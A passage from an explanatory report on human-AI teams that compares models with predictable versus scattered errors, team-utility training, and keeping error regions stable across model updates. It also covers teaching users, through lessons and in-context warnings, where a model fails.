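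| What the user of the clustered model does | Cents per case |
|---|---|
| Catches every error, with no needless overrides | 3.60 |
| Catches 80% of the errors | 3.28 |
| Catches 62.5% of the errors | 3.00 |
| Catches none of the errors | 2.00 |
| Catches every error but needlessly overrides another 10% of cases | 3.20 |
| Catches every error but needlessly overrides another 15% of cases | 3.00 |
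| Catches 80% of the errors and needlessly overrides another 10% of cases | 2.88 |

If she makes no needless overrides, the clustered model stays ahead as long as she catches more than 62.5% of its errors. If she catches them all, she can distrust a region two and a half times too large before she loses the advantage. But moderate numbers of missed errors and needless overrides together put the scattered model ahead, as the last row shows.

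She also has to learn the error region first. Until she does, she accepts everything and earns 1 cent less per case than she would with the scattered model. If she learned nothing for 45 rounds and then learned the whole rule at once, she would need another 75 rounds to make up the loss. A model that stays in use for years can easily give her enough time to do this. One that the developer replaces every few weeks may not, especially if each update moves the error region.

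For the general case, let *e*₁ be the scattered model's error rate and *e*₂ the clustered model's. Let *k* be the share of the clustered model's errors that the user catches, and *n* her needless overrides as a share of all cases. The clustered model is better when

(*l* − *c*) × *k* × *e*₂ > (*g* + *l*) × (*e*₂ − *e*₁) + (*g* + *c*) × *n*

The left side is what she saves by catching errors. The right side is the cost of the extra errors plus the cost of needless overrides. With the numbers above, if she applies the rule perfectly, the left side is 1.6 cents and the right side is 1.0 cents, which gives the advantage of 0.6 cents.

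If the user applies the rule perfectly, the clustered model can make up to (*g* + *l*)/(*g* + *c*) times as many errors as the scattered one before it earns her less. In the game this ratio is 5, so a fully predictable model with 75% accuracy would tie with the 95% model. If an override costs 6 cents, the ratio drops to 2 and the 90% model loses its advantage. If an override costs as much as a mistake, the ratio is 1 and predictability has no benefit.

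The amount of accuracy a developer can give up also shrinks as models improve. At a ratio of 5, it is 20 percentage points for a model that is 95% accurate, but only 4 for one that is 99% accurate.

Both models are extreme cases. Real models usually make some errors that follow a pattern and some that don't. Users can also catch some scattered errors if the model reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, which would reduce the clustered model's advantage.

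### Training for the team's payoff

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, built a calculation of this kind into training. Their assumed user earns 1 for a right decision, loses β for a wrong one and pays λ in effort for each case she solves herself, where she is right with probability *a*. She trusts the model's stated confidence and accepts its answer if that confidence is at least

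*a* − λ/(1 + β)

The assembly-line game fits this formula if 4 cents counts as one unit. Then β is 4, λ is 1 and *a* is 1, so the threshold is again 80%.

Their training objective, called expected team utility, gives each case a score. If *q* is the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer, the score is

- (1 + β)*q* − β if the model is confident enough for the user to accept its answer
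- (1 + β)*a* − β − λ otherwise

The second line doesn't contain *q*, so training gains nothing by improving answers that the user will ignore. It can use the model's limited flexibility on the cases where she relies on the model, whereas ordinary training works on both kinds of case.

The main experiments set *a* = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5. With these settings, the user accepts an answer when the model's confidence is at least 75%, and a person working alone earns 0.5 per case. Bansal and colleagues trained linear classifiers and small neural networks on four real datasets and two artificial ones, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The table shows the linear classifiers' results, with ordinary training before the arrow and team training after it. Only the expected payoff gives credit for confidence.

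| Prediction task | Accuracy | Expected payoff | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| Credit risk (German) | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Death in hospital | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |
| Artificial data ("Moons") | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
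| Artificial data ("Scenario1") | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |

With the neural networks included, expected payoff rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, all but the two on the German credit data. Actual payoff fell on every real dataset with both types of model.

On the FICO data, the classifier learned to report low confidence on every case. The user then solved every case herself, and her payoff was 0.5, the same as without a classifier. The payoff on the reoffending data also ended at 0.5. Users of the original classifiers had payoffs of 0.575 and 0.520, higher than people working alone, which suggests that those classifiers were worth using. Bansal and colleagues instead see the 0.5 results as a reason to question whether some AI advisers should be in use at all.

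The scoring formula probably explains part of this contradiction. Suppose a classifier is 80% confident about a group of cases and is right about 80% of them. A user who accepts its answers earns an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 per case, which is more than they would earn working alone. But the formula gives each right answer 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and each wrong one 2 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.6, for an average of only 0.36. Training would therefore make the classifier less sure about these cases, even though the user should accept its answers. For a calibrated classifier, the formula scores accepting above solving alone only when confidence exceeds about 85%, but the user actually does better by accepting whenever it exceeds 75%.

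A better formula might not have helped much. Bansal and colleagues also searched for the linear classifier with the best actual payoff on the two-feature versions of the real datasets, but the gain on new cases was at most 0.007. On two of the four datasets, the result was slightly worse than with ordinary training because the search had overfitted.

Team training usually raised expected payoff more when the person was less accurate. On the FICO data, it added 0.133 when the person was right 80% of the time but only 0.013 when the person was always right. Gains also tended to shrink as the penalty for mistakes, β, increased. On the hospital data, they fell from 0.066 to 0.008 to zero as β rose from 1 to 3 to 5. On the German credit data, gains instead rose from zero to 0.118 as β rose, but the resulting payoff was still slightly below what a person gets alone.

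This study optimised the team's payoff and had no term for the simplicity of the errors, so the cases on which the classifier is unsure could be scattered across every kind of patient or borrower. It shows that the most accurate model may not maximise a team's expected payoff, but it had no human participants, so it doesn't test whether people would do better with a less accurate model whose errors they could foresee.

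### Which cases to give up

Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, studied a sacrifice of accuracy that users can foresee. In their mathematical model, a person decides whether to hand a case to a machine before she sees its answer. She can use only what she observes about the case, and she knows how well the machine does on average in each category she can recognise.

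In one example, the right action is a number, such as the highest price worth paying for an item. The person can tell which of four categories a case belongs to, but the machine receives different information and can't. In one category the right number is always 40, so the person needs no help there. In the other three it is often much lower. If the designer trains the machine on all the cases, the cases where the answer is 40 distort its answers in the other three categories.

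If the designer leaves that category out, the machine's average squared error when working alone rises from 202 to about 268. But the person now handles the category herself, and the team's error falls from 54.5 to about 5.3. Greenwood and colleagues proved that the most accurate machine can be worse for the team, by an arbitrarily large margin, than the machine that is best for the team.

The gain depends on the machine giving up cases that the person handles well. Finding the best categories to give up is computationally intractable in general, although Greenwood and colleagues found efficient methods for several broad types of problem. A company that wants people to use its product as often as possible may also build a machine that they use in every category, even when they would do better with a more specialised one.

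Giving up accuracy on cases that people find easy could also damage their trust. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) simulated people who trust an AI less if it disagrees with them when they feel confident. The task was to recognise five everyday objects, which people identify well, and five dog breeds, which they often confuse.

| Training goal | AI alone | Person with AI |
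|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Accuracy mainly where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Team accuracy, including the effect on trust | 65.0% | 70.9% |

People alone were right 65.1% of the time. Training for team accuracy lowered the AI's accuracy by almost five percentage points and raised the team's by less than two. An AI that focused on the images people were unsure about lost more accuracy and helped the team less. Amin and colleagues based the simulated answers and confidence on data from real people, but they assumed the effect on trust, so the results can't confirm that users behave this way.

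If users make needless overrides, the clustered model will suffer, because it is always wrong in its region. Some of the StarCraft players became reluctant to use their helper after seeing a few failures. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with a computer, cites a systematic review that found under-reliance on AI to be more common than over-reliance, though this varied a lot with context. So it may be optimistic to assume that users will make few needless overrides.

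### When predictability may cost nothing

A developer who chooses among finished models may not have to give up any accuracy, because many different models often perform about equally well on the same data.

When two models are equally accurate, the cost of extra errors drops out of the formula. In the assembly-line game, each error that a user catches saves 16 cents and each needless override costs 4 cents. The more predictable model is then better as long as its user makes fewer than four needless overrides for every error she catches.

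Statisticians call the existence of many equally good models the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes. *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) defines the Rashomon set as all models of a given type whose training loss is within a chosen margin of the lowest. If this set is large and simpler models can closely imitate more complex ones, the set will also contain simple models.

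Semenova and colleagues tested progressively more complex models on 52 datasets. On every dataset, training error fell at first and then levelled off as complexity increased. A Rashomon set is hard to measure directly, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives a rule of thumb: if very different algorithms reach similar accuracy, a simpler model that is about as accurate may well exist.

The FICO credit data seem to be an example of this. The linear classifier and the neural network in the team-payoff experiments were 72.9% and 72.5% accurate with ordinary training. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) presents a single decision tree that is 72.3% accurate on FICO data. These figures are very close, though they come from separate studies that may have prepared the data differently.

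Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, attributes such ties to noise. When chance partly determines the outcome, as with loans and illnesses, complicated models tend to fit random patterns in the training data and lose their advantage on new cases. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) likewise concludes that developers can expect simpler models to do well on noisy data. But Rudin warns that the effect may be weaker when the input determines the answer, as a photograph of a chair does when the task is to name the object. Very complex networks dominate work on images and language.

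This research is about simple models, but a simple model can have a complicated error region. The noise that makes several models equally accurate also causes random errors, which remain whichever of those models the developer picks. The choice of model can affect where the avoidable errors fall. It may also help users see which cases are close to a coin toss, but it can't help them predict which of those cases the model will get wrong.

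A developer should therefore look for a predictable model among the equally accurate ones before giving up any accuracy. These studies didn't measure how simple the models' errors were, so it's unclear whether the search will succeed.

### When the cost is real

An average payoff can hide what happens inside the error region. The scattered model gets 95% of the cases there right, while the clustered model gets none right. If the region contains the most dangerous cases, such as a rare disease that kills without prompt treatment, the clustered model is safer for those patients only if users catch more than 95% of its errors. If users caught only the 62.5% needed to break even on average, many more of these patients would go untreated than with the scattered model.

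Users can't safely learn such a region by experience. The worker who took about 45 rounds to learn that Marvin failed on small circles would have seen about eleven of them, if all kinds of object were equally common. If a dangerous kind of case made up one in a thousand, she would need about 11,000 cases to see it eleven times, and she might make a serious mistake each time she failed to recognise it.

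A model with clustered errors also encourages people to stop checking its answers outside those clusters. Bansal and colleagues warn that accepting every confident answer can be dangerous in practice, because a model that has always been right may fail unexpectedly when conditions change. They add that underestimating how harmful mistakes are can lead to serious errors, even if the developer trains the model to maximize the team's utility.

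The user must also be able to do the task herself when she takes over from the model. Suppose the user of the clustered model has no Compute button and must rely on her own judgement in the region, earning 4 cents if she is right and losing 16 if she is wrong. She must be right at least half the time there to match the 3.0 cents she would earn with the scattered model. If she does worse, the scattered model, which is more accurate, is better for her even though she recognises every case the clustered one gets wrong.

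Lack of time can be as much of a problem as lack of skill. A driver who knows that her car's automation fails in sun glare may still take over too late, and the formula should then count the error as uncaught. Knowing when the automation fails helps most if she can recognise those conditions well in advance, for example by checking the sun before she sets out. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of an accident-prone hidden driveway that a driver may not know about when she decides whether to hand over control. If nobody is there to take over, the developer gains nothing from predictable errors and should choose the more accurate model.

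The region may also be a group of people. Bansal and colleagues defined parsimony using a hypothetical classifier that failed on patients with particular combinations of age and blood pressure. Short rules that use visible features will often pick out people by age, sex or other obvious characteristics, so a parsimony penalty could concentrate errors on one of these groups.

Suppose the clustered model's region is the 10% of patients who are over 80, and doctors catch 62.5% of its errors. The average payoff is then the same as with the scattered model, but the share of patients over 80 who receive a wrong decision rises from 5% to 37.5%, while for everyone else it falls from 5% to zero. Patients over 80 are worse off unless doctors catch at least 95% of the errors. If doctors do, these patients may even benefit, because a doctor will consider each of their cases personally.

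The people for whom a developer gives up accuracy may also be those whom human decision makers judge least well. Amin and colleagues simulated a university admissions committee that was confident about privileged applicants and unsure about underprivileged ones. Test scores were the better guide for privileged applicants, while grades were better for underprivileged ones. When privileged applicants made up more of the data, the best single model moved towards the rule that suited them. If a developer gave up accuracy on underprivileged applicants, the committee would be poorly placed to correct the model's errors. Ordinary training can also reduce accuracy on a small group, because errors on that group have little effect on the average.

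Retraining could make the neglect permanent. Greenwood and colleagues point out that if a developer retrains a model on data from its past use, the data shift towards the categories in which people rely on it. Patients whom doctors always handle themselves would gradually disappear from the training data, so the model would have little chance to improve on them.

A developer can try to avoid this by choosing among equally accurate models. Semenova and colleagues suggest that a large Rashomon set may contain models that meet fairness constraints. The developer could set a maximum rate of wrong final decisions for each group and reject any model that exceeds it, even if its error region is simple. Checking this requires data on the decisions people make with the model's advice, because the model's own error rate doesn't show how many of its mistakes people catch.

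## Keeping the error region stable when the model is updated

Users learn where one version of a model fails, but developers replace models often, and ordinary retraining doesn't account for which cases the old version got right. The new version may make fewer mistakes overall but make some in cases that users have stopped checking. This was the problem for the doctor whose classifier was replaced by a more accurate one that made errors on elderly patients.

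Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs that rely on the software still work afterwards. Bansal and colleagues applied the term to models that advise people, calling an update compatible if users can still trust the model where it used to be right.

### The compatibility score

An update is locally compatible with a user's mental model if the new model is right on every case where she trusted the old model and it was right. It is globally compatible if the new model is right on every case the old model got right, whether or not users trusted it. A doctor who already overrides a classifier on all patients with kidney disease loses nothing if an update adds errors on those patients, so the update could be locally compatible for her but not globally compatible.

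Developers with many users can seldom keep track of what each one believes, so Bansal and colleagues measure how close an update comes to global compatibility:

*C*(*h*₁, *h*₂) = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that the old model gets right)

Suppose a hospital tests the doctor's two classifiers on 1,000 patients, 100 of them elderly. The old classifier makes 50 errors, none on elderly patients, and the new one makes 20, all on elderly patients.

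| | New classifier right | New classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old classifier right** | 930 | 20 |
| **Old classifier wrong** | 50 | 0 |

The score is 930/950, or 97.9%, even though the new classifier is wrong about one in five elderly patients and the doctor accepts its advice on all of them. The score would be the same if the 20 errors were scattered among all the patients the old classifier got right. A developer should therefore also calculate the score for groups that users are likely to recognise, such as elderly patients, for whom it is only 80%.

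A high score also means little if the new classifier is very accurate. If the two classifiers' errors were unrelated, the expected score would equal the new classifier's accuracy of 98%, and the doctor's update scores slightly lower.

### An update in the middle of the game

Bansal and colleagues tested updates in the assembly-line game. Workers played 150 rounds, and after 75 of them Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. There were three groups:

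- **Same error region.** Marvin became more accurate, but the rule describing its errors did not change.
- **Compatible error region.** The rule gained a condition, for example from "blue and square" to "small, blue and square", so Marvin made no new errors.
- **Incompatible error region.** The new rule also had three conditions, but it covered some objects that Marvin used to get right.

Workers who received the compatible update did better than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80% accuracy, and workers who received the incompatible update did worse. Performance rose while workers learned the first error region and then levelled off. The update disrupted performance, which levelled off again as workers adjusted. All three updates brought Marvin to the same accuracy, so accuracy can't explain why one helped and another did harm. This makes the result more convincing than the comparison of short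 and long rules in the same game.

Relying on an outdated rule can be costly. The table gives workers' average earnings after the update, in cents per round, assuming the old error region covers 20% of objects, the new one covers 15%, and the incompatible region doesn't overlap with the old one. Before the update, a worker who knew the rule earned an average of 3.2 cents per round.

| What the worker does after the update | Compatible | Incompatible |
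|---|---|---|
| Keeps following the old rule | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| Accepts everything | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Follows the new rule | 3.4 | 3.4 |

After a compatible update, the old rule still works and only leads to some needless overrides. After an incompatible one, the worker would do better to forget the old rule and accept everything. Compared with no update, she loses 3 cents in each round she follows the old rule and gains 0.2 cents in each round after she learns the new one. If she took 20 rounds to switch, she would need another 300 to make up the loss. Workers in the experiment had only 75 rounds after the update, so the result doesn't show that an incompatible update is harmful in the long run.

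### Penalising new errors

To make updates more compatible, Bansal and colleagues add a second term to the training loss:

*L*c = *L* + λc × *D*

Here *L* is the ordinary loss, *D* is what they call dissonance, and λc sets how much compatibility matters. They tried three versions of *D*:

- **New-error dissonance** repeats the ordinary loss on cases the old model got right and is zero on all others. With λc = 2, a mistake on a case the old model got right costs three times as much as the same mistake elsewhere.
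- **Imitation dissonance** penalises the new model on every case for giving different probabilities from the old one.
- **Strict imitation dissonance** does the same, but only on cases the old model got right.

Suppose the old model gave the correct answer a 60% probability for one patient and a 30% probability for another. For the first patient, new-error dissonance pushes the new model towards 100%, while both kinds of imitation push it towards 60%. For the second, new-error dissonance and strict imitation have no effect, but plain imitation pulls the new model towards the old model's mistake.

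Before testing these losses, Bansal and colleagues checked how compatible ordinary updates are. They trained one classifier on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Classifier | Prediction task | AUROC, old → new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Reoffending | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Linear | Credit risk | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Linear | Death in hospital | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 |
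| Neural network | Reoffending | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Neural network | Credit risk | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Neural network | Death in hospital | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every update improved the AUROC, but the new classifier was wrong on between 24% and 60% of the cases the old one got right. The 60% figure is puzzling. If the old classifier was right about at least half of the patients, the new one was wrong about at least 30% of all patients, whereas a linear classifier in the later team-payoff experiments predicted deaths in hospital with 88.1% accuracy. A different cut-off between "will die" and "will survive" might explain the gap, but the AUROC can't show whether it does, because it doesn't depend on the cut-off.

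With the new loss, developers could trade some performance for compatibility by raising λc. For the linear classifier, compatibility could generally rise at first with little loss of AUROC on all three tasks, but further gains lowered AUROC more. New-error dissonance gave the best trade-off on all three. The imitation versions did worse because they copied the probabilities of a model that was trained on only 200 examples and was less accurate and less well calibrated.

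All of these losses protect every right answer equally, even where a particular user never relied on the model. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapted the penalty to each user. In one test, the average improvement in the trade-off ranged from −6.4% to 10.2% across eight versions of this method, and results for individual users varied widely.

### Image classifiers

Engineers who update image classifiers have the same problem, even when no person is learning the error region, because other software may depend on the old model's answers. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defines a negative flip as a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of all cases that flip this way, so it equals the old model's accuracy multiplied by (1 − *C*).

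Developers can move a model's error region just by training it again. In one comparison, two copies of the same network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights, were both 78.3% accurate but differed on 10.4% of the test images. If half of those differences were negative flips (right answers that become wrong), replacing one copy with the other would cause new errors on 5.2% of the test images with no gain in accuracy.

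Yan and colleagues tried several ways to prevent this with a smaller network. The old network's error rate was 30.24%, except in the last row of the table, where it was 26.07%. The compatibility scores are calculated from the published rates.

| How the new model was trained | Error rate | Negative flips | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.29% | 6.44% | 90.8% |
| Extra weight on images the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% | 91.8% |
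| Imitation only where the old model was right | 31.52% | 5.25% | 92.5% |
| Imitation everywhere | 31.12% | 3.90% | 94.4% |
| Imitation everywhere, six times as strong where the old model was right | 30.47% | 2.35% | 96.6% |
| Old and new models each an average of 16 networks | 25.98% | 1.70% | 97.7% |

The second row uses the same reweighting as new-error dissonance, which had worked best in 2019. Here it helped only slightly, and on a second set of photographs, of plants and animals, it increased negative flips from 7.77% to 11.07%. Yan and colleagues' focal distillation, in the fifth row, did much better. A likely reason imitation worked here but not in 2019 is that Yan and colleagues' old model was as accurate as the new one, so copying it did less harm.

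Averaging many networks worked best because it evens out random differences between training runs, but running 16 networks for every image takes too much computation for most large systems. Later work also addresses updates that add new categories. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a training method that preserves the gap between a model's score for the right answer and its scores for the alternatives, but warns that the model may then learn the new categories less well.

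### New versions of language models

In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) studied language models adapted to particular tasks, and cited the 2019 work on mental models as a reason for the study. When they replaced Llama 1 with Llama 2 on a test of choosing sensible endings to short descriptions, accuracy barely changed, from 72.7% to 72.9%, but 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong.

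Their remedy is to train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, using both versions as teachers. Where the adapted model already predicts the next word (or piece of a word) correctly, training pulls it towards the new version, and elsewhere towards the old one. This cut negative flips by 40% in the Llama update and raised accuracy to 79.5%. Part of that reduction came from making fewer errors overall. Yan and colleagues suggest dividing the negative flip rate by the rate expected if the two models' errors were unrelated. By that measure, flips fell from 52% of the expected rate to 41%, a reduction of about a fifth. The method did poorly when the old model was very weak. For one update on school mathematics, where the old model had solved only 3.4% of the problems, it lowered accuracy by three percentage points and negative flips by only 2%.

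More recent measurements show that new versions still get many questions wrong that the old versions got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested five updates of small open-weight models, released between late 2023 and April 2025. The table gives the share of the old version's right answers that the new version got wrong (1 − *C*). The change in overall accuracy, in percentage points, is in brackets.

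| Update | Multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 29.3% (+2.1) | 2.6% (+3.1) | 12.0% (+1.2) |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 29.1% (−0.6) | 8.1% (+4.8) | 19.8% (+6.1) |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | 28.3% (+1.8) | 23.6% (+12.7) | 23.3% (+13.0) |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | 27.4% (+8.2) | 4.2% (+9.2) | 10.4% (+6.1) |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | 24.7% (+14.2) | 4.9% (+35.6) | 25.4% (+18.3) |

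The old versions got at most 42% of the multiple-choice questions right, and the models had to answer without reasoning step by step. Some of the correct answers lost in the update were probably lucky guesses.

Asking each question many times helps separate real changes from luck. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times each before and after two of the same updates. Most questions showed no reliable change, often because both versions nearly always got them right or nearly always got them wrong. Among the questions that could reveal a change, Llama 3.1 reliably improved on 34% and got worse on 28%, while Qwen 3 improved on 47% and got worse on 39%. Testing each question only once missed 42% of the reliable changes and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged questions.

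Updated commercial models also get some questions wrong that earlier versions got right. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) asked a series of OpenAI models, from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 900 questions 50 times each. In every comparison, performance reliably improved on some questions and reliably declined on others. Even where the overall score rose, performance reliably declined on up to 8.3% of questions. The amount of regression also depends on how users phrase their instructions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) used Google's Gemini models to judge how well documents matched search queries. Moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 caused regressions of 4.8% with one prompt and 11.5% with another.

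These benchmarks count lost answers but don't test whether people notice them. Some losses fall within subjects that a user could recognise. Cacioli found that the updated Llama model got worse at physics and the updated Qwen model got worse at law. A lawyer might notice the second change after a few bad answers, though she couldn't have predicted it from either overall score.

The old version's confidence only partly predicts which answers an update will break. On multiple-choice questions, Sheng and Lu found that the answers the new version lost were mostly ones the old version had been unsure about, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.84 on MMLU-Pro. On HumanEval, the AUROCs were only 0.44 to 0.64. They also tested sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. In the best of three examples, this recovered 29% of the lost answers and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. Accuracy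 did not improve in the other two, and the researchers had chosen the warning signals after seeing the results.

A developer can limit how many correct answers an update loses instead of choosing a weight like λc. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that trained updates this way and applies the idea to abstention. A model that learns to decline unanswerable questions may also start declining questions it used to answer correctly, so the method checks how many correct answers the model would lose before setting the threshold for declining.

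### When the old error region is a bad one

An error region can be hard to learn even after an update with a perfect compatibility score. In the game, the compatible update replaced a two-condition rule with a three-condition rule. After several such updates, describing the region could take a long list of exceptions. An update that fixed a random half of the errors on blue squares would also score 100%, but it would make the remaining errors stochastic. Experienced users could still safely follow their old rule, though they would override the model needlessly more often, while new users would have a harder region to learn.

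Compatibility can also conflict with the parsimony penalty. Model A, which got 80% of small red squares and large blue circles wrong, had a complicated error region, and Model B, which got every red square wrong, had a simple one. If a developer replaced A with B, 15% of all objects would go from right to wrong. Because A got 80% of all objects right, the compatibility score would be 65/80, or 81%, and a loss that penalises new errors would discourage the change. A developer who wants a simple error region should therefore try to get one in the first version, before users have learned a complicated one.

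Penalising new errors may also perpetuate unfairness. Suppose the old classifier classifies 95% of younger patients correctly but only 50% of elderly ones. With λc = 4, the cases it got right count five times as much in training as the others, so the average weight is 4.8 for younger patients and 3 for elderly ones. Elderly patients then have less influence on the new classifier than they would in ordinary training.

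Echterhoff and colleagues argue that when a new version can't answer correctly, it should preferably repeat the old version's wrong answer, because users may have found ways to cope with familiar mistakes. They acknowledge that a new version that learns from the old one could also pick up its biases, but they did not test this.

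## Telling users where the model fails instead of changing it

If users can't foresee a model's errors, its developer could leave the model unchanged and tell them where it fails. This alternative is the main objection to training for a simpler error region, because users keep the more accurate model and nobody has to retrain it. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, add that developers often can't easily repair a known failure. The repair may need expensive new data, and fixing one problem often causes others.

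### Lessons before users start

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a system called IntegrAI that finds rules about when to use a model and turns them into lessons. In their main test, people had to say whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. The method has five steps:

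1. **Record what people do now.** Twenty-five people labelled photographs, first alone and then with the model's help. Their choices show where people rely on the model too much or too little.
2. **Turn each photograph into an embedding.** This is a list of numbers, produced by a neural network, that is similar for similar items. The network handles both pictures and text, so the phrase "highway at night" gets numbers close to those of photographs of one.
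3. **Search for regions.** A region consists of all the cases within some distance of a central point, plus advice to use the model or ignore it. The system adds regions one at a time, each time looking for the one where its advice would prevent the most mistakes.
4. **Describe each region in words.** A language model reads captions from inside and outside the region and writes a description. The system then finds an outside photograph that fits the description well and an inside one that fits it badly, and asks for a better description. In one case, this changed a description of highways at night into one of uncongested highways at night.
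5. **Teach the regions.** Users see the model's overall accuracy and then take a lesson on each region. They label an example, learn whether they and the model were right, and read the description and the advice. At the end they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

These regions depend on the user's skill as well as the model's, so they don't exactly match the regions where the model makes errors. A model that gets 40% of foggy photographs wrong is still worth using on them if people get half of them wrong.

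The second test used GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard benchmark of school and professional subjects. The table shows the share of final answers that were right.

| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with model, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with model, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
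| Lessons, plus advice beside each case | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Advice beside each case, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On traffic lights, people who took the lessons scored 5.4 percentage points higher than people who had the model but no lessons (*p* = 0.042). No other group did significantly better than the group without lessons. But people who got practice and feedback without descriptions of regions reached 80.4%, only 2.2 points below those who took the full lessons (with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4 points), so the study can't show that the descriptions themselves helped.

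The lessons made no difference on the multiple-choice questions. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that people could already tell from GPT-3.5's explanations when it was unsure, and that the gap in accuracy between the model and the people was too wide for the lessons to help. Someone who is right about half the time gains from overriding the model only on questions where it is right less often than that.

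IntegrAI may also have taught people the wrong regions. When the researchers planted regions in simulated data, the regions IntegrAI found matched them poorly, scoring between 0.02 and 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

### A lesson can't be shorter than the error region

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the lessons had failed on multiple-choice questions. They first asked whether there was anything worth teaching, using two measures for any group of questions:

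coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / right answers in the group

The system that made 50 errors in 1,000 cases made 40 of them in a recognisable group of 100. The group's coverage is therefore 40/50, or 80%, and its error ratio is 40/60, or 0.67. A rule about this group would be well worth learning.

Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model gets at least a third of the group wrong. They applied this threshold to 4,900 school mathematics problems, grouped by the skill each one tests. Five skills qualified for GPT-3.5, covering 37.6% of its errors, but only one qualified for the stronger GPT-4o, covering 11.2%. A user who had fully learned to expect errors on that one skill would still have no warning of almost nine-tenths of GPT-4o's errors.

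These figures support the main reply to the objection. A lesson describes the model's errors as they are, so if the errors follow no short rule, users must either learn a long list or miss most of the errors. Only changing the model can shorten the list. But the figures may understate what can be taught. Sorting the problems another way might capture more errors, and the researchers excluded one skill with 0% accuracy as an outlier, even though it would have given users a very clear rule.

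Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find the groups they had identified. A language model scored how well each description a method produced matched the true group, from 1 to 5. IntegrAI averaged at most 3.25, and descriptions that score 3 often leave out something important. Giving GPT-4o all the wrong answers and asking what they had in common usually worked better, with averages of up to 4.47.

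Finally, they scored people on predicting the model's failures rather than on their final answers, which also depend on people's own knowledge. They asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions, taught them the descriptions from the 2023 study, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting the model's failures (*p* = 0.0009). The questions were the same both times and there was no untaught comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

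The lessons also made people worse at predicting failures in some subjects. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios, apparently because they applied descriptions to questions that didn't fit them.

### Warnings beside the cases they concern

Cabrera and colleagues avoided this problem by displaying the rule only when it applied. Their messages, which they call behaviour descriptions, describe how a model performs on a particular kind of case, for example that it is 20% accurate. They recommend keeping messages short, making them something users can act on, and covering only common or serious failures. The advice to keep messages short comes partly from the assembly-line experiments on parsimony, so this approach also works best when the error region is simple.

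They tested the messages with 225 online workers on three tasks. Workers had to spot fake hotel reviews, say what satellite photographs showed, or identify birds. On each task, some worked alone, some had an AI system's answers, and some had the answers and the messages. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers, which let the researchers fix where the errors fell. Each worker saw 30 cases:

| Cases | Share the AI got right | Example from the review task | Message |
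|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | Any review | No |
| 5 | 40% | Fewer than 50 words | Yes |
| 5 | 20% | More than three exclamation marks | Yes |

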